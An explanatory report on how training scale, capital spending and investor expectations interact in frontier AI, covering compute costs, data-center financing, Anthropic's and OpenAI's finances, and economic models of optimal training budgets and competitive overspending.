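# Training scale, capital and investor expectations in frontier AI

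## How scale, spending and expectations are linked

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial-intelligence models at a given time. The handful of companies that train them are called frontier developers and include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Each generation of their models has used more computing power, or compute, than the last. For most of their history, the independent developers, those without a rich parent company, have spent more on compute than they earned from customers. Investors and lenders covered the difference because they expected later models to earn far more.

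Spending, scale and expectations form a loop. A developer uses more compute to train a better model. That model brings in revenue and leads investors to expect more revenue from the next one. Investors therefore supply more capital, which the developer spends on chips, buildings and electricity for a larger training run.

OpenAI (2026) calls its version of the loop a "flywheel", in which more compute leads to better models, better models to better products, and better products to revenue that the company can reinvest. This description leaves out outside investors, although OpenAI published it in an announcement that they had committed $122 billion. The company was then taking in about $2 billion a month, so the round equalled roughly five years of revenue at that pace. At this stage, money raised on expected revenue could fund much more than actual revenue could.

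Developers expect more compute to produce better models because of an observed regularity called a scaling law. When they train larger models on more data with more compute, prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve, which developers can extend to estimate how good the next model will be. Each further cut of the same proportion takes the same multiple of compute, so each step costs far more than the one before. Scaling laws describe only prediction error, not whether customers will pay more for a model with a lower error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that extra compute in initial training still improves models, though a growing share of the gains comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards.

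### Who stands at each link

| Participant | What it puts in | What it gets back | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Processors that train and run models | Sales revenue | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| Data-center builders | Buildings, power supply, cooling | Construction fees and rent | Oracle, SoftBank |
| Hyperscalers | Computing capacity on the largest scale | Cloud fees, and better products of their own | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta |
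| Neoclouds | AI chips for rent, which they buy largely with borrowed money | Rent | CoreWeave |
| Frontier developers | Models | Revenue and new capital | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Customers | Payment by use or by subscription | Use of the models | Businesses, individuals |
| Shareholders | Capital | Part ownership | SoftBank, Amazon, investment funds |
| Lenders | Capital | Interest and repayment | JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Blackstone |

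Many of these companies belong in more than one row. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and owns part of it. Alphabet is a hyperscaler, the parent of Google DeepMind, a designer of AI chips and a large shareholder in Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind.

### What compute is for

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The final training run produces the released model. It accounts for only part of what a developer spends on building models, because researchers first test their ideas in smaller experimental runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, made this distinction in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending. Research compute covers experiments, failed runs and the final run. Inference is running a finished model to answer users.

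Revenue comes from inference, while research compute is a bet on later models. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. The split is approximate because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

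### Following one dollar

Nearly half of what businesses paid for Claude in those six months went first to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). These companies sell Claude through their cloud services, bill the customer and keep a fee. Anthropic spent about 20% of its total revenue on sales, marketing and partner fees, mostly on the fees.

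For each dollar Anthropic earned, it spent 55 cents on compute. About 15 of those cents went to serving paying customers, at least 36 to training, research and internal use, and the rest to free access for other users. Including salaries and all other expenses, Anthropic spent about $1.04 for each dollar it earned, and investors' money covered the extra four cents. A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, compute alone came to 201% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

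The 55 cents then go to the owners of the hardware. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the parts of the compute bill as cloud fees, data-center rent, equipment leases and energy. A cloud company that receives this money has already paid for the chips and buildings, and it uses the income to recover that spending and to buy more. Google spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of the technical part went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest went on data centers, with expected lives of seven to 40 years.

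Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, while running costs cover what a company uses up as it operates, such as wages, electricity and rent. A chip that Amazon buys is capital expenditure for Amazon but a running cost for a developer that rents it. The owner spreads the price over the asset's life, so $6 billion of servers with a six-year life appears as a cost of $1 billion a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) accordingly counts the compute that each developer uses separately from the compute it owns.

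Investors fund frontier AI companies through equity or debt. Equity is money given in exchange for shares. The company never has to repay it, and shareholders gain only if the company prospers, but there is no limit on how much they can gain. Debt must be repaid on schedule with interest, however the business does, and lenders earn no more than that interest. Shareholders can therefore back an uncertain but potentially very large success, while lenders look for dependable income. Convertible notes fall between the two, as loans that the investor may swap for shares.

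Selling securities raises money for compute only when the company itself issues them. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it will receive nothing from shares sold by existing holders. A high share price still helps a developer, because each new share it issues raises more money.

When an investor in an AI developer is also its supplier, some of the money invested may return to the investor through sales. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents much of its compute from them. Such arrangements are called supplier financing or circular financing. They bring in capital that the developer might not find elsewhere, but they make it harder to tell how much of a supplier's sales depends on its own money.

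### Annualized and earned revenue

Investors often judge a developer by its annualized revenue, a recent period's revenue projected over a full year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is much higher than the revenue it earned over the past year. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, which implies a little under $4 billion in a month. The company earned about $19.7 billion over the twelve months to the end of June.

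Both figures are correct, and the gap between them reflects growth. This kind of projection assumes only that the latest pace will hold, so it can turn out too low as well as too high. For example, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, a pace of $67 billion a year. It is misleading to compare an annualized figure with costs from an earlier, cheaper period, or to treat it as money already received.

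### How capital and scale became tied

In May 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, reported in *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The hardware for the biggest runs still cost single-digit millions of dollars. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought that a sufficient economic incentive could sustain it for several more years. Two months later Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable.

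A later note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that compute for the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the earlier trend implied about ten doublings. The estimate depends on one person's search for large experiments, and it does not show that money was the reason for the slowdown.

OpenAI had already concluded that it needed far more money than donors would give. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while serving its mission. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that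 July. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Fortune, 2019).

At that point the loop did not include revenue. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and planned to focus on technology instead of commercial products, so its investors were investing on expectations alone.

After ChatGPT launched in 2022, OpenAI reached $1 billion in revenue within a year, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief defended the company's spending in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), which compares its annualized revenue with its compute, measured by the electrical capacity of the data centers. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reproduces the figures: 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024,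 and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. Annualized revenue was around $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. That ratio is strikingly steady, but three data points cannot establish that compute caused the revenue. Growing demand would also have led OpenAI to rent more compute, and new capital paid to expand both the compute and the business.

The hyperscalers' budgets followed. In autumn 2025 the forecasts of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon for that year's capital spending together passed $380 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο* (2025), a Greek report of CNBC's count. For 2026 the same four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, breaks the total down:

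| Company | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$720–740 billion** |

The total is a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes spending on ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's large retail business, and it leaves out Oracle and the neoclouds. Most of the new capacity is not used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute.

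### Amplifiers and brakes

The loop gain is the further percentage rise in spending that an initial 1% rise produces after one full trip round the loop. If the further rise is 1.2%, each round is larger than the last. If it is 0.6%, the effect dies away. The same arithmetic applies to a fall in spending.

Several things raise the gain. Anthropic reports that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply, so new capacity sells quickly. Investors provide money before the revenue arrives, and some suppliers finance their own customers.

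Each link between scale, spending and expectations has limits. Under the scaling laws, each improvement of the same size costs more than the last. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030, though they also allow for a sharp acceleration. Spending also takes time to produce capacity. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Cash is another limit, because Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations generated.

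Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to guess how much customers will want by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would go bankrupt if he misjudged the growth rate by a single year, or if it grew fivefold a year when he had planned for tenfold. In the longer run, the size of the economy limits scaling. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation.

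## How larger training runs become capital requirements

The bill for a training run starts with a count of its operations, or FLOP. Bengio and colleagues think the largest runs now exceed 10²⁶ of them, a one followed by 26 zeros. Dividing that total by the operations a chip completes in an hour gives the number of chip-hours. Multiplying by the price of a chip-hour gives the cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

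Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for a model's initial training. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 93 million hours of H100 time. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI takes as the typical rental price for 2024, the run costs about $185 million.

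The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, so the cost of the largest runs should grow about 3.4 times a year, close to the dashboard's own figure of 3.5.

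The match is partly luck, since the two trends cover different years. An older Epoch AI estimate, that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35 times a year, would give 3.7. Either way, cheaper computing has offset only a fifth to a quarter of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and developers have had to pay for the rest. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Scarcity can temporarily reverse the gains. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices per chip-hour had risen about 30% that year.

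Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, shown below, follow the same pattern. Epoch AI bases each run's cost on the months it occupied its cluster, the group of linked chips that trains the model. The last column is cost divided by compute.

| Model | Released | Operations | Cost (2023 dollars) | Cost per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $6.50 |
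| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $1.30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $1.00 |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold and its cost 250-fold. Over those five years, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year and cost by a factor of 2.9, so the price of an operation fell by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

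Over a longer period, the growth in cost looks slower. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Chips and staff were the main costs of developing key models such as GPT-4. Other server components and the network connecting the servers also took large shares, while energy accounted for only 2–6%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts cost growth at the leading edge at a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, a range that includes both estimates.

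Bengio and colleagues put the cost of computing alone at about $500 million for a current frontier run, and they expect $1–10 billion for the next generation. Extending the 3.5-fold annual trend from Grok 4 gives $1.75 billion by mid-2026 and about $6 billion by mid-2027, both within that range. Direct evidence on the newest runs is limited because developers of closed models have disclosed little about their size since early 2025.

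Not every release follows the trend of rising training compute. OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5, which Epoch AI describes as an exception. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on a range of tests.

### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

A developer can perform more operations in a training run by using more chips at once, using faster chips or running them for longer. The three effects multiply. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports on an Epoch AI study of 500 large AI computing systems. The study found that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, which together raised computing power about 2.6-fold a year.

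Growth at the top has been faster since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. The record for power capacity has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from newer chips that do more computation per watt.

Longer training runs account for most of the remaining growth. In a sample of 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.4 gives 4.6, close to the fivefold trend. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold gain over ten years to number formats with fewer digits, which let a chip do more operations per second, and a fourfold gain to longer runs.

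For a developer short of capital, the easiest way to scale up training is to run it for longer. A cluster that trains for six months instead of three does twice the computation without more chips. But run length has an economic limit, because the developer is stuck with the training methods and chips it had when the run began.

Suppose a developer wants a finished model on a fixed date and starts training T years before it. A longer run does more work in proportion to T, but its methods and chips are T years out of date by the end. The useful compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g is the yearly rate at which methods and chips improve. This is largest when T = 1/g, and any longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later. Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold and chip performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold.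 These rates make g about 1.4, so the best run lasts about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027. The 90% intervals are 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date. Both estimates depend heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, which could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. The calculation leaves out growth in training budgets, because a developer can probably add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

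Once training runs stop getting longer, all growth in compute has to come from hardware. If compute per run keeps growing fivefold a year and chips get 1.6 times faster each year, a developer whose runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year needs about 2.2 times as many chips each year. With run length fixed, it needs 3.1 times as many. After two years, that means nearly ten times the original number of chips instead of five times.

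While training runs are getting longer, the purchase price of the cluster needs to rise only 2.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.49), even though the cost of each run rises 3.4-fold. Once runs can't get any longer, both rise 3.4-fold a year unless training compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI considers such a slowdown possible after 2027. Developers could avoid it by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

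### Buying a gigawatt to train for four months

The cost of a training run is a poor guide to how much money someone had to raise before it could begin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, a power draw of 300 megawatts and hardware that had cost $7 billion. Grok 4, released that July, had an estimated training cost of $500 million, about a fourteenth of the cost of that hardware.

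The two figures differ because Epoch AI counts the value that hardware loses during a training run, plus the energy. A run takes months and a cluster lasts for years, so Epoch AI's figure includes only a small part of the purchase price. But if the run needs a new cluster, the owner has to buy all of it before the run can start.

A data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, enough power for around a million US homes, shows the size of the difference. For a typical site of this kind, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion in up-front spending and $0.9 billion a year in operating costs. To compare the two, accountants turn the up-front sum into a capital charge, the yearly amount that repays an investment over its useful life with the return its funders require:

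capital charge = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required yearly return and n is the useful life in years. Epoch AI sets the yearly charge at 24% of the price for servers and networking and 13% for the building. A 9% return would give roughly these percentages if the equipment lasted 5.5 years and the building lasted 14.

These figures imply that about $24 billion of the purchase price pays for servers and networking, and $14 billion pays for the building, its power connection and other facilities. The yearly charges are about $5.8 billion for the first group and $1.8 billion for the second. Operating costs bring the total to $8.5 billion a year, and a four-month run accounts for a third of that, or $2.8 billion. The owner needs $38 billion to buy the site, more than 13 times the cost of the run.

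Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates how much compute ten gigawatts could supply. Scaled down to one gigawatt, its estimate implies that about 370,000 chips at 30% utilization would perform around 6 × 10²⁷ operations in four months, some 12 times as many as Grok 4 took to train. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs will reach this size early in 2027.

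Estimates of the purchase price vary, partly because people count gigawatts differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers, but closer to $30 billion for each gigawatt the whole facility draws, because cooling and other overheads use some of the power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost per gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. The chairman of Foxconn, which manufactures AI servers, put it at up to $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

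Actual financing deals involve similar sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than one gigawatt of Google-designed chip systems for Anthropic, and $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centers to house such equipment. Adding the chip and data center costs per gigawatt gives around $45 billion.

How long the equipment stays useful affects the cost of a run more than the price does. Epoch AI's model gives an annual cost of about $13 billion if servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The last row of the table uses Foxconn's figures of $1.3 billion a year for electricity and six times that for hardware depreciation, and excludes any return to funders.

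| Assumption | Yearly cost of one gigawatt | Charge to a four-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's main case | $8.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $13 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Equipment lasts seven years | $7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Foxconn's figures for Vera Rubin | $9.1 billion | $3.0 billion |

In every case, the owner has yet to recover most of the purchase price when the run ends. It will recover the rest only if other training runs, experiments or paying customers keep the site in use for years afterwards. If the developer rents the chips, the owner is a cloud company, which will want some assurance that the rent will continue.

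The largest sites are already outgrowing earlier projections. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater data center would cost more than $100 billion by its completion in September 2027. Even if hardware is only two-thirds of that, its cost would be roughly twice what the earlier projection implies for that date.

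### Final runs within research compute

Even a correct figure for the final run leaves out most of a developer's research compute, which also goes to experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of models it released.

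Epoch AI's estimate rests on figures that OpenAI gave to investors and that journalists later saw. They showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research.

The estimate for the largest final run, GPT-4.5, assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. The 10% is therefore imprecise, but even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

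Newer evidence comes from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with their own cost estimates for the models each company released. They matched spending to models released a quarter later, because developers pay for compute months before a release.

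| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

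All three shares measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle between jobs and after a job fails, and this happens more often during experiments than during a final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Nobody outside the leading developers has a more recent breakdown of their spending. Anthropic's 2026 accounts do not separate final training runs from other research and internal use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the division of research spending among staff, data and different uses of compute as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

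The older ratios still give a sense of scale. If a developer's final runs for a year cost $2.8 billion, as in the gigawatt example, OpenAI's 2024 ratio would imply about $30 billion of research compute and MiniMax's about $12 billion. Some developers now have compute budgets of that size. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

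## Why developers keep raising training budgets

On current trends, a frontier training run costs about 3.5 times as much as one a year earlier. Whether the extra spending makes sense depends on how much better the larger model is and how much more customers will pay for it.

Researchers have measured the first of these closely. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its average prediction error is called the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law:

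loss = L₀ + A ÷ n^α + B ÷ d^β

Here n is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and d is the number of tokens in the training data. L₀ is the error that remains however large the model gets, and A and B are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training takes about 6nd operations.

To halve the avoidable part of the loss, a developer needs nearly eight times the parameters and more than eleven times the data, which together require roughly 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes just under three years, and the price of a training run rises more than thirtyfold over the same period.

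### A model of the profit-maximizing developer

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, combine scaling laws with the standard economics of a firm. Their firm trains one language model, sells its output by the token and has no competitors. It chooses the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell so as to make the most profit. Three equations describe its situation:

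q = min(a·n^α, b·d^β)

p = ω·f(q) − δ·t

cost = (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Quality of the model, which rises as its avoidable prediction error falls |
| n, d | Parameters and training tokens |
| a, b | Parameter efficiency and data efficiency, which better training methods raise |
| α, β | How slowly quality rises with size and data (both about 0.3) |
| p, t | Price per token and number of tokens sold |
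| ω | Overall scale of what customers will pay |
| δ | How far the price must fall to sell one more token |
| E | Operations that a dollar buys |
| γ | How fast willingness to pay flattens as quality rises (it sits inside f) |

The "min" in the first equation means that quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, so adding parameters without adding data doesn't improve the model. This is a simplification, since under the Chinchilla law more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. In the cost equation, 6nd is the compute for training and 2nt is the compute for inference, so a larger model costs more to train and more to run for every token sold.

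The function f turns quality into willingness to pay. Hao and Merrill assume that each potential customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. As quality rises, it passes more of these thresholds. How the thresholds are spread out gives

f(q) = (1 − q^−γ) ÷ γ, or ln q when γ = 0.

At γ = −1 the thresholds are evenly spaced, and each extra unit of quality adds as much as the one before. At γ = 0 each doubling of quality adds the same amount. When γ is above 0, willingness to pay approaches a ceiling. If quality goes from 10 to 20, f rises by 10 when γ is −1, by 0.69 when γ is 0 and by 0.05 when γ is 1. Hao and Merrill treat γ = 0 as a reasonable default and −1 as the most generous case.

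For a given model, the firm sells tokens until one more would no longer add to profit, which gives t = (ω·f(q) − 2n/E) ÷ 2δ. It also keeps parameters and data in balance, because an excess of either costs money and adds no quality. When α equals β, the best amount of data is a fixed multiple of model size, d = ρn, where ρ = (a/b)^(1/α). The firm then has only n left to choose, and its training bill is 6ρn² ÷ E, so doubling the model's size quadruples the bill.

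### When compute is the limit, and when data is

This last step has no neat exact solution, so Hao and Merrill derive upper bounds on the best training bill. When the firm can get all the data it wants, the bill grows no faster than

a²E ÷ ρ when γ = 0, and

a^(−2γ/(1+αγ)) × (E/ρ)^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ)) otherwise.

At γ = 0, doubling hardware efficiency E lets the training budget at most double. At γ = −1, the budget can rise in proportion to E^1.86, so doubling E lets it grow by a factor of up to 3.6. Cheaper computing may therefore lead a profit-maximizing firm to spend more on training, because it can now afford a larger model that earns more.

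The result reverses when data runs out. If only D tokens exist, the firm uses all of them, D determines the model's size, and the training bill is roughly proportional to D² ÷ E. Twice the data would justify four times the spending, but chips that are twice as efficient would halve the bill, since the firm has no more data to spend the savings on. For the bill to grow 3.5-fold a year, the supply of useful data would have to more than double every year. Hao and Merrill conclude that if modern runs are short of data, spending is growing faster than profit can justify.

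### Testing the model against the trend

Hao and Merrill examined the case where compute is the limit, using three yearly growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard in May 2026: fivefold for training compute, 1.37-fold for hardware efficiency and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. They split the algorithmic growth evenly between a and b, so that each grows by a factor of √3 a year. At γ = 0, the bound on training spending is then 3 × 1.37, or 4.11-fold a year, which is below the observed fivefold growth. The bound equals five when γ is about −0.77, which would mean that willingness to pay hardly flattens as models improve.

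This comparison mixes units, since the fivefold figure counts operations and the bound applies to dollars. We recalculated it in dollars with Hao and Merrill's formulas. Spending on training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, which is within the γ = 0 bound, and the break-even γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.60.

The γ = 0 bound is a weak test, even though the result appears to favor the developers. The first formula allows 4.11-fold growth a year at γ = 0, but the second gives only 1.37-fold as γ approaches zero from below. The second formula's growth rate falls to that level from 2.1-fold at γ = −0.3, although customers whose willingness to pay flattens more slowly should justify more spending. The 4.11 is a loose ceiling, and −0.60 is the more informative result.

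A larger problem is how the model represents algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given quality is proportional to (1/a)^(2/α), or about a^−6.7, so if a grew by a factor of √3 a year, the compute needed would fall about 39-fold. To match the threefold annual fall that Epoch AI estimates, a should grow by a factor of only about 1.18 a year. The table shows how this changes the bounds.

| γ | Yearly growth bound, with a growing by √3 | Yearly growth bound, with a growing by 1.18 |
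|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| −0.60 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| −0.77 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| −1 | 8.6 | 2.9 |

(For γ = −1, Hao and Merrill report 7.59, but their formula gives about 8.6.) After the correction, spending growth of 3.5-fold exceeds the bound at every value of γ in the model. The margin at the bottom of the table is small, because the bound at γ = −1 reaches 3.4 to 3.9 if chips improve by 49% a year, as they have since 2023, or if algorithms improve faster than threefold. So the trend fits the model only if willingness to pay barely flattens.

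Even there, the figures are upper limits, and the best budget may grow more slowly. When inference is a small part of costs and γ is below zero, making the model 1% larger raises the training bill by 2% and revenue by about 2α|γ|%. Profit is then highest when training spending is a fraction α|γ| of revenue, which is at most 30%, so training budgets can grow only in step with revenue.

Hao and Merrill hold ω fixed, so revenue rises only because the AI model gets better. But the market has also been growing as businesses find uses for the models. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's count, while its compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. A firm growing like this can raise its training budget quickly without spending a larger share of its revenue. Growth rates also don't show whether a budget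 started at the right level. A company that once had too little capital to train the model it wanted would sensibly raise its budget faster than the optimal rate in Hao and Merrill's model until it caught up.

Hao and Merrill's result also depends on chips continuing to improve, and the AI researcher Tim Dettmers has argued that they will stop. A fivefold rise in operations would then mean a fivefold rise in dollars, which Hao and Merrill find too fast even at γ = −1. In the other direction, γ might be below −1, which would make each gain in quality worth more than the one before. Sam Altman of OpenAI made roughly this claim in 2025, when he called the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential in nature" and saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has an interest in the conclusion and that his claim is not well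 defined. They leave out the possibility that better models speed up research on later ones, which would make each model worth more than its own sales.

### Racing for rank

Hao and Merrill analyze a firm with no rivals, and they name competition as the obvious extension. A real developer's revenue depends partly on whether its model beats the others. Economists call a contest that rewards rank a tournament, and steep rewards for rank can lead every contestant to spend too much.

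Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots*, works out this argument in a short section that applies results about people's investment in their own education to AI companies. Kuhle starts from the fact that wages are distributed so that they rise exponentially with skill, and supposes that the same holds for chatbots. If an investment of I dollars buys skill equal to ln I, the expected payoff is proportional to I^c, where c measures how steeply rewards rise with skill. With c below one, each dollar adds less than the last, and there is a best amount to spend. With c above one, each dollar adds more than the last, and once spending is large enough to be profitable, the firm keeps spending until lenders refuse to give it more.

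In this setting, a few very large winners pull the average payoff well above the typical one. As c approaches one, the investment that looks best in advance exceeds the median payoff, so more than half of those who make it lose money. Kuhle expects the same to happen to AI companies and compares the outcome to a student loan crisis in AI debt.

Rivalry adds to the pressure. Kuhle lets a fraction s of the reward for skill depend on a firm's own ability and the rest on being better than the average:

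expected payoff = K × e^(c·yᵢ − (1−s)·c·ȳ) − Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the firm's expected skill, ȳ is the average skill of all the firms, and K is a constant. Each firm treats ȳ as given and expects the full gain from improving. When all of them improve together, ȳ rises too, and each firm gains only a fraction s of what it expected. Suppose half the reward comes from relative position (s = ½) and c is also ½. In Kuhle's equations, each firm then spends about 2.5 times what would be best for the firms jointly and earns about a sixth less profit, but no firm can do better by cutting back alone.

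"Too much" here refers to the firms' own joint profit. Kuhle's calculation leaves out customers, who gain from the race by getting better models at lower prices. Kuhle also assumes that rewards in AI are steep, without measuring them. Kuhle cites Google's plan, early in 2026, to spend $185 billion on capital projects in a year, after taking in $165 billion of cash, as evidence that firms are near their financial limits.

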